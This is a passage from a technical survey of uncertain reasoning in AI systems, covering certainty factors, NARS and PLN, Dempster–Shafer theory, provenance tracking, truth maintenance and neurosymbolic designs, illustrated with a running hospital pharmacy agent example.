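Rules in ordinary logic avoid this difficulty because they apply regardless of how someone learned that their conditions hold (a property called detachment) and of what else that person knows (locality). If two lines are parallel, for example, they never meet. Certainty factors treat uncertain rules as if they had both properties. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1986) argues that the restrictions this places on a set of rules are rarely valid in practical applications.

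In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), the computer scientist Judea Pearl drew a general distinction from such cases between extensional systems, like MYCIN, and intensional systems. Dechter (2011), in the course slides *Probabilistic Reasoning*, which draw on Pearl's book, summarizes the difference. An extensional system treats uncertainty as a kind of truth value attached to each statement or rule, and computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. An intensional system attaches probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and its rules constrain those worlds. Extensional systems are fast because each rule can fire without checking anything else. Intensional systems handle cases like the earthquake correctly, and researchers can test their parameters against data, but these systems must check what else is relevant before acting on a piece of evidence.

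ProbLog handles the earthquake correctly because it is intensional. NAL's formulas are extensional in form, since they compute each conclusion's numbers from the premises of that step alone. Wang accepts that a belief can lose support when something else explains the evidence, but leaves this to NARS's memory and control mechanisms. PLN's formulas estimate probabilities over possible sets, but PLN also applies them one step at a time.

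Extensional rules also tend to require judgments that people find hard to make. MYCIN needed rules that run from symptom to disease, but doctors find it easier to say how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is also more stable. During a measles outbreak, the share of allergic patients who get a rash stays about the same, but the share of patients with a rash who are allergic drops. If a belief store holds only the rule from rash to allergy, someone has to keep updating that rule as other diseases become more or less common.

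### One report counted three times

Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems?*, describes a listener who hears on the radio that the Chernobyl accident may have killed several thousand people. Television and newspapers report the same, and the listener becomes more convinced. The listener then learns that all the reports came from one unconfirmed telephone interview, so their belief should drop again. A system that applies the certainty-factor rules treats the three reports as if they were independent.

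The same double counting can happen in the pharmacy. Suppose four patients took a new drug without harm. A journal article, a drug registry and the manufacturer's leaflet each report these four patients without identifying them, and the agent stores all three reports. NAL's revision rule adds them up to 12 good cases out of 12, with a confidence of 0.92. The correct total is 4 out of 4, with a confidence of 0.80. If the hospital requires a frequency and confidence of at least 0.9, the agent can release the drug because of this error. NARS's check for shared evidence would not help, because nothing in the three reports shows that they overlap.

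A possible-worlds system such as ProbLog makes the same mistake if its program lists the three reports as independent facts. Henrion noted that the best-known systems of the time, including Bayesian networks as people then used them, could not distinguish correlated sources from independent ones without help. A modeler can correct the calculation in a Bayesian network by adding the telephone interview as a common cause of all three news reports, but a certainty-factor system has no way to represent that information.

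A logic makes assumptions about dependence even if it has no way to state them. If two statements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and it is 0.36 if they are independent. MYCIN took the smaller of the two values for "and", here 0.6, which assumes the greatest possible overlap. Henrion compared the claim that such systems make no assumptions to coping with an Alaskan winter by adopting a language without a word for snow. Goertzel suspects that NARS also makes unstated assumptions about dependence, as its results sometimes resemble those of PLN's independence-based formula. He also calls PLN's own independence assumption crude.

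### Two doctors and a brain tumor

Dempster–Shafer theory, a forerunner of subjective logic, lets a source assign weight to a set of possibilities, such as "meningitis or concussion", without dividing it between them. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their weights, discarding the products where the sources contradict each other, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised a well-known counterexample, which the R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01. The products are:

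| | First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | First doctor: tumor (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
| Second doctor: tumor (0.01) | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumor |

Dempster's rule discards 0.9999 of the total. The remaining 0.0001 is assigned to the tumor diagnosis, and rescaling raises it to 1, so the system assigns full confidence to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

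The result follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it zero weight, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If neither can be wrong about that, only the tumor is left, and Bayes' rule would give the same answer for independent evidence of this kind. But few doctors would mean the zero literally. If each doctor moved just 0.001 from the favored diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, the tumor would get about 0.05, and meningitis and concussion about 0.48 each.

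Other rules treat the disagreement differently. If the doctors had equal amounts of evidence, NAL would average their estimates, giving the tumor a frequency of 0.01 and the other two diagnoses 0.495 each. The R Project's page also uses a disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right. It puts 98% of the weight on "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them. Which rule is appropriate depends on how reliable the doctors are, and we can't tell that from the four numbers they supplied. But a system that uses Dempster's rule could at least report how much weight it discarded. Here that would be 0.9999, and the pharmacist could see from it that the sources contradict each other almost completely.

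### Must beliefs form one consistent distribution?

Supporters of ordinary probability argue that any other way of handling degrees of belief leads to inconsistency. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a drug is safe, and also 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not. Whoever sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Henrion points out that anyone who acts on beliefs that violate the laws of probability is open to such a set of bets, called a Dutch book. The physicist Richard Cox reached a similar conclusion in 1946 without using bets. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, and that the numbers for compound statements depend consistently on those for their parts. From these assumptions he derived the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

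NAL violates Cox's first assumption because it represents plausibility with two numbers instead of one. It avoids the simplest Dutch book, since its expectations for a statement and its negation add up to 1, but this protection does not extend to larger sets of statements. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases and the system has no evidence about any of them. NAL gives each disease an expectation of 0.5. If the system treats these expectations as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the patient has a given disease, it will pay $1.50 for all three. Only one ticket will pay out, so the system is certain to lose $0.50.

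The inconsistency can affect a hospital agent's decisions even though the agent does not place bets. With no evidence, the agent assigns "meningitis" an expectation of 0.5. It also assigns 0.5 to "some disease other than meningitis", although that covers two diseases with an expectation of 0.5 each. Its choice can therefore depend on whether someone lists those two diseases separately or together.

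Wang replies that a system with limited knowledge and time cannot keep all its beliefs consistent with a single probability distribution. New information may contradict what it already believes, and it cannot check every statement against every other. Each NAL statement therefore rests on its own body of evidence. Wang says this approach works better under these conditions, though not necessarily under others.

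Wang also argues that a probability distribution does not record how much evidence it rests on. Wang (1993) concludes in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* that the distribution alone does not contain the information needed for revision in general. Bayesians usually respond by also storing a distribution over the probability itself, such as a drug's rate of harm, which Henrion lists as one way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Wang objects that one would then have to ask how good that second distribution is, and so on without end. The disagreement is over whether a true rate exists. If it does, a Beta distribution over that rate records the amount of evidence.

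Wang is right that full consistency requires a lot of computing resources. A complete distribution over 40 true-or-false statements needs more than a trillion numbers. Bayesian networks need far fewer because they use independence assumptions, as Temple University's *Uncertain Reasoning* explains. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponentially growing computation in the worst case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answers to within a fixed error is NP-hard too. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) adds that early probabilistic logics scaled poorly and "largely glossed over" where their probabilities came from.

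These results rule out a method that is fast and accurate on every problem. But they apply to the worst case, and many real networks are sparse enough for exact inference. For others, Henrion recommends drawing a random sample of possible worlds and reasoning within each. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the network, and shared causes need no special treatment, although accuracy depends on the size of the sample. Any practical system has to approximate somewhere, and NAL's formulas are one way to do it. However, the difficulty of exact inference does not show that NAL's errors are small, let alone smaller than those of sampling.

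### When a neural network supplies the numbers

In many hybrid systems, a neural network takes an image or text and assigns a probability to each symbol, and logical inference then uses those probabilities. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives an example in which a network takes a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs probabilities for happiness, coffee and a publication. The system multiplies these probabilities as if the three were independent. Assuming independence is convenient, but the paper's definition of neurosymbolic AI does not require it.

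Emile van Krieken and colleagues examined the effects of this shortcut in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). It can cause errors even with two symbols. Suppose a smudged label says either "amoxicillin" or "ampicillin", and the image gives no reason to prefer one. The network should assign a probability of 0.5 to "amoxicillin only" and 0.5 to "ampicillin only". But if it gives each name an independent probability of 0.5, each of the four combinations gets 0.25, including "both" and "neither".

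No other pair of independent probabilities, p and q, works either. The probability of both names is pq, which must be 0, so p or q must be 0. But then one of the two correct readings also has a probability of 0, which rules out the even split. If training rewards the network for satisfying the rule that exactly one name is correct, it maximizes p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which reaches 1 only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Training therefore pushes the network toward full certainty in one of the drugs, although the image does not support that.

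In this small example, the logic could recover the even split from p = q = 0.5 by discarding "both" and "neither" afterwards, but training on the rule moves the network away from those values. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) that models making this assumption can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of symbols. Some researchers had doubted that the assumption limits real systems. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), van Krieken and colleagues replaced the single independent guess with a process that fills in the symbols over several steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The new models were more accurate than other neurosymbolic systems and well calibrated on tasks that included visual path planning and rule-based driving.

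In the pharmacy system, even careful logic cannot recover uncertainty that the network has already removed. If the network reports amoxicillin with a probability of 1, the belief store and every later calculation treat that as certain.

### Do the numbers match outcomes?

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence, in the everyday sense, matches how often it is right. Of the claims it gives 80%, about 80% should be true. There appears to be no published study of how well calibrated NARS or PLN is on real tasks. Goertzel compares the two logics' formulas with each other, but the formulas could agree even if neither matched the world.

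NAL's confidence measures how stable a belief is, not how likely it is to be right, so it is not meant to pass such a test. The expectation is a better candidate because it is supposed to guide bets on the next case. A tester could collect several hundred statements with an expectation near 0.9, wait for the next case of each, and count how many go the predicted way. The tester should test derived beliefs separately from those based on counted cases. A count of similar, independent cases is a reasonable guide to the next one, but a belief derived through several rules also depends on every assumption in those rules.

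Good decisions don't show that a system's confidence values are accurate. A program can recommend the right antibiotic as long as it ranks the options correctly, even if all of its numbers are too high. Heckerman recalls that MYCIN's creators defended certainty factors by pointing out that the program performed as well as human experts. In 1986, Henrion called for careful study of when schemes like certainty factors can be relied on, and cited evidence that popular ones perform quite poorly in some circumstances.

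A correct ranking is not enough to set a safety threshold. If the hospital allows its agent to release drugs above a certain expectation, it needs to know how often those drugs cause harm. This takes a lot of data when the harm is rare. To be 95% sure that fewer than one patient in 1,000 comes to serious harm, the hospital would need to see about 3,000 patients treated without serious harm to any of them.

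## What does a record of provenance make possible, and what does it cost?

When three publications reported the same four patients, the pharmacy agent counted twelve, because nothing in its store linked the reports. A record of provenance can supply that link, so a program can detect when two beliefs rest on the same evidence. It also helps people find everything that depended on a source they no longer trust. But a complete record can become very large, so most systems keep only part of it.

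### Counting source A twice

If the agent pooled source A's report with itself, it would count 38 good cases out of 40. Its confidence would rise from 0.952 to 0.976 without data from any new patients.

An agent could easily count the same evidence more than once by accident, because under Pei Wang's specification, NARS keeps both original beliefs after pooling them. After pooling sources A and B into 20 good cases out of 25, the agent may come across source A's original belief again. If it counted source A four times in total, it would have 77 good cases out of 85, a frequency of 0.906. That would pass the hospital's threshold of 0.9, which the correct pooled frequency of 0.80 does not.

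NARS guards against this by numbering its inputs. Each belief has an evidential base, a list of the inputs behind it, and a derived belief inherits the lists of both its premises. Before pooling two beliefs, NARS compares their lists. If source A's report is input 1 and source B's is input 2, the pooled belief has the list 1, 2 and source A's original has the list 1. Both lists contain input 1, so NARS does not pool the two beliefs. It runs the same check before deduction and its other two-premise rules, to avoid circular arguments.

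However, the check compares only input numbers, so it misses the overlap between the three publications. If a clerk enters source A's report twice, NARS gives each entry its own number, and confidence still rises to 0.976. An operator could prevent both errors by numbering the original studies instead of the entries, if each publication identifies its study.

The check can also be too strict. NARS will not combine a belief based on sources A and B with one based on A and C, even though B and C are independent. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) addresses a similar problem in subjective logic. If a doctor vouches for two colleagues who both report on a drug, the standard operators count the evidence about the doctor's reliability twice. The paper's alternative uses the doctor's reliability only to scale down what each colleague reports, so the agent can safely add the two reports.

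### Shortened lists

An evidential base grows with every inference, so implementations limit its length. Hahm's *NARS Python* sets the limit at 30 inputs. Under Wang's specification, the system interleaves the lists of the two premises and drops whatever exceeds the limit. In a test from *narust-158 0.3.1*, a Rust version of NARS, merging the list [4] with [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 4, 3, 2]. With a limit of three, the result is [1, 4, 3], and input 2 is missing.

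If input 2 is source B's report, the conclusion still depends on source B, but its record no longer shows this. The agent could count source B again, and a search for everything that depends on source B would miss this conclusion. Wang acknowledges that the system may fail to recognize shared evidence in beliefs derived from many inputs, and considers this inevitable when resources are limited. Conclusions with many inputs are also the hardest for a person to check.

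### Withdrawing source B

Suppose the agent uses the pooled belief to judge whether the drug is safe for a patient named Maria, and investigators later discover that source B invented its cases.

| Belief | Inputs | Before (frequency, confidence) | After withdrawing source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is safe for this type of patient, from source A | 1 | (0.95, 0.952) | Unchanged |
| Same statement, from source B | 2 | (0.20, 0.833) | Withdrawn |
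| Same statement, pooled | 1, 2 | (0.80, 0.962) | Withdrawn |
| Maria is this type of patient | 3 | (1.00, 0.90) | Unchanged |
| Drug is safe for Maria | 1, 2, 3 | (0.80, 0.69) | (0.95, 0.81), from inputs 1 and 3 |

An operator can find the affected beliefs by searching for lists that contain input 2. Source B's report and the pooled belief must both be removed, which leaves source A's original belief as the agent's best estimate. The agent must then rederive the conclusion about Maria from source A alone. Any belief without input 2 in its list can stay as it is, as long as the list is complete.

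The withdrawal also allows the agent to release the drug, since source A's numbers alone meet the hospital's rule. Someone who wanted the drug released could try to discredit source B. The hospital would need to check withdrawals as carefully as reports.

All this was easy because the original beliefs were still in the store. But NARS has limited memory and forgets beliefs over time. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that NARS does not track how much each input contributed to a belief. If the agent had forgotten source A's original belief but not source B's, the operator could recover A's report by subtracting B's 1 good case out of 5 from the pooled 20 out of 25. If it had forgotten both, the pooled belief's list would still name inputs 1 and 2, but the operator could not work out from it what source A had reported. The operator would have to delete the pooled belief and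 get source A's report again.

A list such as 1, 2, 3 also fails to show whether a conclusion needs all three inputs or would still follow from only some of them.

### Truth maintenance

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store the justifications for each belief. For example, an agent can conclude that Maria can take the drug if it believes the drug is safe for her type of patient and she is not allergic to it. The agent has two reasons to believe she is not allergic, either of which is enough: a skin test and a record that she once took the drug without a reaction.

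If the laboratory reports that the skin test was faulty, the system marks the test result as "out", meaning that it no longer accepts the result. It then checks the beliefs that the test justified. Her treatment record still justifies "Maria is not allergic", so that belief stays "in", and so does everything that follows from it. If the record turns out to belong to another patient, "Maria is not allergic" has no justification left, so the system marks it "out" and then does the same to "Maria can take the drug". The system now has no grounds for believing that Maria is not allergic, but it does not conclude that she is.

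Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, stores every set of assumptions that is sufficient for a belief. If A stands for the drug's safety, T for the skin test and R for the treatment record, then "Maria can take the drug" has two sets, {A, T} and {A, R}. To see what follows without the skin test, the program ignores every set that contains T. It doesn't have to trace the justifications again, so it can easily compare several scenarios.

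However, the number of sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. If a conclusion has ten conditions and each has two independent grounds, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sufficient sets. With twenty conditions, there are more than a million. Doyle's system would need only 40 justifications for those twenty conditions, plus one for the conclusion, but it has to work through the justifications again whenever something changes.

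Both systems treat a belief as either accepted or not. An agent that also needs frequencies or probabilities has to combine them with the record of justifications.

### Provenance as algebra

Databases have a similar problem when they combine entries from many sources. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, proposed recording each result's origin as an algebraic expression. Each input gets a letter. The system multiplies inputs that a derivation uses together and adds alternative derivations. For "Maria can take the drug", the expression is

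`A·T + A·R`

In a talk quoted in course slides from Northeastern DataLab, Tannen explained that both operations are needed because recording only which inputs were used together is "basically like keeping a log", while judging trust also requires recording the alternatives.

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey familiar rules, such as A·(T + R) = A·T + A·R. It does not need subtraction. We can use the same expression to answer different questions by taking its values from different semirings. Suppose 1 means "accepted", 0 means "withdrawn", addition is "or", and multiplication is "and". Setting only T to 0 then leaves A·R, so the conclusion is still accepted. With ordinary whole numbers, setting every letter to 1 gives 2, the number of derivations. Green and colleagues showed that several existing kinds of database calculation, including some with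 probabilities, are special cases of this method.

*Scallop* (2023) applies the idea in a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules. The language attaches a tag to every fact and updates the tags as it reasons. Its 18 types of tag differ in how much they record. The table compares four options for Maria, assuming independent inputs with probabilities of 0.95 for A, 0.9 for T and 0.8 for R.

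| Method | Calculation | Result | If the skin test is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both proofs | 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) | 0.931 | The remaining proof gives 0.76 |
| Keep only the best proof | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.855 | No proof remains; the program must run again |
| Smallest value for "and", largest for "or" | min(0.95, max(0.9, 0.8)) | 0.90 | Only a number remains; the program must run again |
| Multiply for "and", add for "or", up to 1 | 0.95 × min(1, 0.9 + 0.8) | 0.95 | Only a number remains; the program must run again |

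Only the first method gives the exact probability, but this calculation is #P-complete in general, so it can take exponential time, as can exact inference in Bayesian networks. Counting uncertain facts can be just as slow. Scallop therefore lets the programmer limit the number of proofs it keeps. The default is one, but three usually works well, according to the paper.

This limit has the same drawback as a shortened evidential base. The best proof for Maria uses the skin test, so with the default setting Scallop discards the proof that uses her treatment record. If the test then turns out to be faulty, the tag gives no support for the conclusion, even though the treatment record is still good evidence. Rerunning the program restores the conclusion at 0.76, but this requires all the original inputs.

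### When a language model writes the memory

So far, the program has recorded the premises of every step. A language model that writes notes for an agent may not record what each note depends on, so those dependencies have to be reconstructed. In *TRACE* (2026), one step proposes earlier notes that a new observation might invalidate, and a second step checks each proposal. For instance, if a traveler changes destination, a hotel recommendation for the old one no longer applies. Language models carry out both steps, so the method cannot guarantee that it finds every dependency.

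In *PACMI*, Yiqi Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent can do if the links between notes, claims and decisions already exist. They describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for notes in ordinary language. When new evidence replaces a note, PACMI marks the note as superseded, then follows the links to mark the claims it supported as needing verification and the decisions that used those claims as historical.

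On 300 questions about 100 cases, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Without the step that follows the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six notes, and the model could see up to five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new evidence anyway. Links may matter more in a large store, but the researchers supplied them by hand, and an agent would have to record them correctly itself.

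The experiment also gives a reason not to delete withdrawn beliefs. A method that rewrote outdated notes got only 42% of questions about the past right, while PACMI, which keeps the old text, got them all right. If the pharmacy erased source B, nobody could explain a week later why the agent had refused to release the drug.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, version and reason for each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved. In its experiments, this helped one language model make the same repairs with fewer calls. When another model could revise a note, it sometimes spread an error from an earlier note.

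### Withdrawing a fact from a language model

People can also tell a language model directly that a fact no longer holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on this. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority.

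The models switched correctly in 93.1% of cases where another candidate had the highest score, but kept B in only 46.7% of cases where B also had the highest score and was still the right answer. They had all answered correctly before the retraction. Letting them reason briefly first raised the rate of correctly keeping B to 74.5%. Two sets of logic problems showed the same weakness, but a task about tracking changing situations showed the reverse when models answered without reasoning. In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average. Training on a particular task helped much more with that task than with others. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

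Maria's faulty skin test poses the same kind of problem. A truth maintenance system keeps the conclusion that she is not allergic because it has recorded her treatment history as a separate justification, whereas a language model has to work out that the treatment history is still enough to support the conclusion.

Removing a fact from a model's weights is a different task, called machine unlearning. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the relevant data, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the information or only suppressed it. Holmov and colleagues found that model editing only suppresses it. With a belief store, an operator can at least confirm that an entry is gone and rerun the inferences that used it.

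A hybrid system has this advantage only for information that stays in the store. If developers had trained the neural network on source B's report before anyone discovered the fraud, deleting the report from the store would not change the network.

### Deciding which sources to trust

Provenance can also help an agent decide how much weight to give a claim in the first place. Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, score each stored statement on five signals, each from 0 to 1:

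- whether it has a valid digital signature
- the reputation of its source
- its freshness, which declines with age
- the completeness of its provenance record
- the share of independent sources that confirm it

By default, the trust score is the average of the five. Two sources count as independent only if their records show no common origin. Under this rule, the three publications that reported the same patients would not count as independent if the store recorded where their data came from.

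To check a claim, the system compares the most trusted statement for it with the most trusted statement against it. It accepts the claim if the score in favor is above 0.5 and exceeds the score against by more than 0.3. It rejects the claim if the score against meets the same two conditions, and otherwise returns "indeterminate". Because only the most trusted statement on each side counts, an attacker gains nothing by adding many weak ones. In NAL, by contrast, every additional report that passes the overlap check raises confidence.

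The following scores come from two of Farrugia and Dingli's examples, the claims that aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) and that NSAIDs are safe for people with chronic kidney disease.

| Source | Position | Signature | Reputation | Freshness | Completeness | Corroboration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Aspirin is an NSAID | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.765 |
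| Wikidata | Aspirin is an NSAID | 0 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.402 |
| European Medicines Agency | NSAIDs are not safe | 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.739 |
| Health blog | NSAIDs are safe | 0 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.244 |

Farrugia and Dingli tested the system on 50 medical claims, using a store of 98 statements. It accepted 30 claims, rejected 1 and left 19 indeterminate, including all 12 that applied only under certain conditions, such as having a particular disease. They present the indeterminate verdicts as appropriate caution, since the small store lacked the necessary evidence. But they did not measure how many verdicts were correct, and no clinicians had independently checked the claims. They also assigned the reputation scores themselves and wrote the logical form of each claim by hand.

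None of the five signals directly measures whether a statement is true. Suppose source B, which has a reputation of 0.9, invents a new report, signs it and gives it complete provenance. Even with no corroboration, the report scores 0.78, higher than either official agency in the table. If nothing in the store contradicts it, the system will accept it. In Farrugia and Dingli's own example, the European Medicines Agency's statement decided the verdict with a corroboration score of 0. This contradicts their claim that a fabricated statement would need confirmation from another trusted source before it could materially affect a verdict.

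A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. To find out that source B invented its patients, someone would have to compare its report with hospital records or try to reproduce its results.

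## How are neural networks connected to uncertain logics?

So far, the pharmacy agent's reports have reached its belief store as ready-made statements. In a real hospital, most of the information would come from drug labels, doctors' notes and web pages, and a neural network would have to convert it into a form the logic can use. Researchers have built systems in which a network supplies probabilities to a logic program, translates text into formal statements, writes out reasoning steps for a program to check, or runs the whole agent and occasionally consults a logic engine. The logic has a different role in each design, so it can catch different mistakes.

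### Networks that supply probabilities

In ProbLog, the programmer specifies the probabilities of the basic facts. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets some of those probabilities from a neural network instead. A statement whose probability comes from a network is called a neural predicate.

The standard demonstration is adding handwritten digits. During training, the system receives two images and the correct sum, but not the individual digits. The network takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A logical rule then adds the two digits.

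Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the correct sum is 8. Early in training, the network gives the first image a 0.6 probability of being a 3 and a 0.4 probability of being a 5. It gives the second image probabilities of 0.2 for 3, 0.7 for 5 and 0.1 for 6. Multiplying a digit's probability for the first image by a digit's probability for the second gives the probability of that combination.

| | Second image: 3 (0.2) | Second image: 5 (0.7) | Second image: 6 (0.1) |
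|---|---|---|---|
| First image: 3 (0.6) | 0.12, sum 6 | 0.42, sum 8 | 0.06, sum 9 |
| First image: 5 (0.4) | 0.08, sum 8 | 0.28, sum 10 | 0.04, sum 11 |

Two combinations add up to 8, so the program gives that sum a probability of 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. For the first image, raising the probability of a 3 helps more than raising the probability of a 5, because the second image is more likely to be a 5 (0.7) than a 3 (0.2). Over many pairs, the network learns to recognize single digits from labels that give only sums. In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiment, DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that had to predict the sum from both images at once.

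Wrong labels also shape what the network learns. If someone had labeled this pair 9, only "3 and 6" would fit, and training would push the network to read the second image as a 6. In some other tasks, correct labels fit more than one reading of the images, so the network can learn unintended meanings for the symbols.

DeepProbLog is one of 26 systems that De Smet and De Raedt fit into a single definition of neurosymbolic inference. For a finite number of possible worlds, the definition amounts to

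`F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)`

where φ is the statement in question and the sum runs over the possible worlds ω. The logic function l picks out the worlds that count, and the belief function b, which usually comes from a neural network, gives each world a weight. In the digit example, each cell of the table is a possible world. The logic function is 1 for the two cells with a sum of 8 and 0 for the others, the belief function is the probability in the cell, and the result is 0.50. The full definition uses an integral instead of a sum, so it also covers continuous quantities such as a patient's temperature.

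The logic function can also return values between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. De Smet and De Raedt use the example rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication. If happiness has the value 1, and coffee and a publication have 0.5 each, one common fuzzy logic adds the two halves and counts the rule as completely satisfied. If the same numbers are independent probabilities, there is a 25% chance of having neither coffee nor a publication, so the rule holds with a probability of 0.75. A pharmacist who sees 0.5 next to a statement needs to know whether it means "half true" or "50% likely".

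Neither NARS nor PLN is among the 26 systems. If a network reads a label as "amoxicillin" with probability 0.95, a developer who wanted to pass this reading to NAL would still have to choose a confidence for it.

A language model can also supply truth values. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), the model outputs whether it could verify or refute each basic statement, and the logic derives conclusions from those outputs. A sound logic derives only what follows from its inputs, and a complete one can derive everything that follows, but neither property guarantees that the model's outputs are true.

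### Language models that translate text into logic

A leaflet contains rules and exceptions as well as simple facts, so a system that reads it needs more than a probability for each symbol. Gabriel and Wang describe a three-stage pipeline. First, a language model is meant to translate an English problem into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements such as "everyone who loves drawings and values creativity is artistic". A compiler then converts the formulas into Narsese by fixed rules. It involves no learning and always gives the same output for the same formula. Finally, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for real-time use, runs the program and answers the question.

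Gabriel and Wang built a benchmark of 1,000 problems for this pipeline, adapted from a collection written with a language model and checked with a theorem prover. The 400 easy problems need one or two steps of reasoning, the 300 medium ones three to five, and the 300 hard ones six to nine. The correct answer is always True, False or Uncertain. ONA reads the statements, runs 20 inference cycles and then receives the question. An answer with a frequency of at least 0.50 counts as True, and one with a frequency of at most 0.05 counts as False. Anything in between, or no answer at all, counts as Uncertain.

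These cut-offs suit puzzles whose premises are true without exception, but they would be dangerous for judging drug safety. If a drug harmed 500 of 1,000 patients, the statement "this drug is safe" would have a frequency of 0.50, and the cut-offs would label it True.

The cut-offs also ignore confidence. The premises in Gabriel and Wang's sample program have no stated truth values. With the default confidence of 0.9 in Brady's ONA-based version of NARS, nine deductions in a row would lower confidence to 0.35, but frequency would stay at 1.0 and the answer would still be True. The benchmark can therefore test whether a program has the right logical structure, but it barely tests how NARS weighs evidence.

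Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA's answer matched the known label, so every reference program in the benchmark runs and gives the right answer. But this filter also removed every problem that the compiler or ONA got wrong, and they do not report how many there were. ONA would score 100% on the remaining reference programs whatever its real error rate. The filter can also keep a problem that ONA got right for the wrong reason, such as when the label is Uncertain and ONA gave that answer only because it ran out of cycles.

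The compiler changes the meaning of some formulas. It turns "A implies B or C" into two rules, "A implies B" and "A implies C". From a leaflet's statement that a certain rash means an allergy or measles, the compiled program would infer that a patient with the rash has both. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that the two rules are stronger than the original formula, but consider this acceptable for a controlled benchmark.

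The compiler treats "exactly one of" similarly. Consider the rule that a patient who takes exactly one of two blood thinners needs a weekly test. The compiler produces rules under which anyone on either drug needs the test, and adds that anyone on one drug is not on the other. The original rule left open whether a patient was taking both, which is the case a hospital would most want to notice.

The compiler can also change questions. If it cannot translate a compound question, it keeps only the first part it can use. "Is the drug safe and approved for children?" might become "Is the drug safe?", and a pharmacist who saw only the answer would not know that the part about approval had been dropped.

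ONA can't detect any of these changes, because the statements it receives are well formed. A language model's own translation errors can be equally hard to spot. "All penicillins are not safe for Maria" could mean that none are safe or only that some are not, and the model has to pick one. It might also write `kidney_disease` in one statement and `renal_disease` in another. ONA would treat these as unrelated terms and probably return Uncertain, as if the evidence were missing.

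To train better translators, Gabriel and Wang propose minimizing

`L = L_text + λ·L_exec`

where L_text measures how far the model's output differs from a reference translation, L_exec is lower when the resulting program gives the right label, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term gives credit to a formula that looks different from the reference but works just as well. It could also reward bad translations, since a program that produces no answer gets the label Uncertain and would be "right" on every problem with that label. Gabriel and Wang recommend reporting how often a model's programs actually run, in addition to its accuracy, which would expose some of these cases.

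Gabriel and Wang have not yet trained such a translator. They released a version of Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, that reads the English problem and picks one of the three labels. It writes neither first-order logic nor Narsese, and they report no accuracy figures for it. Their work provides a way to test whether language models can write good Narsese programs, but no evidence yet that they can.

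### Language models whose steps a program checks

In PCRLLM, the language model does the reasoning itself but must write each step in a form a program can check. Li and colleagues have the model read a problem in ordinary English and answer it in two steps. For each step, the model lists two premises, the conclusions and the NAL rules it used, with a truth value and an evidential base for every statement. A program then derives all the conclusions NAL allows from the same premises and compares them with the model's, much as a proof assistant such as Lean checks a mathematical proof.

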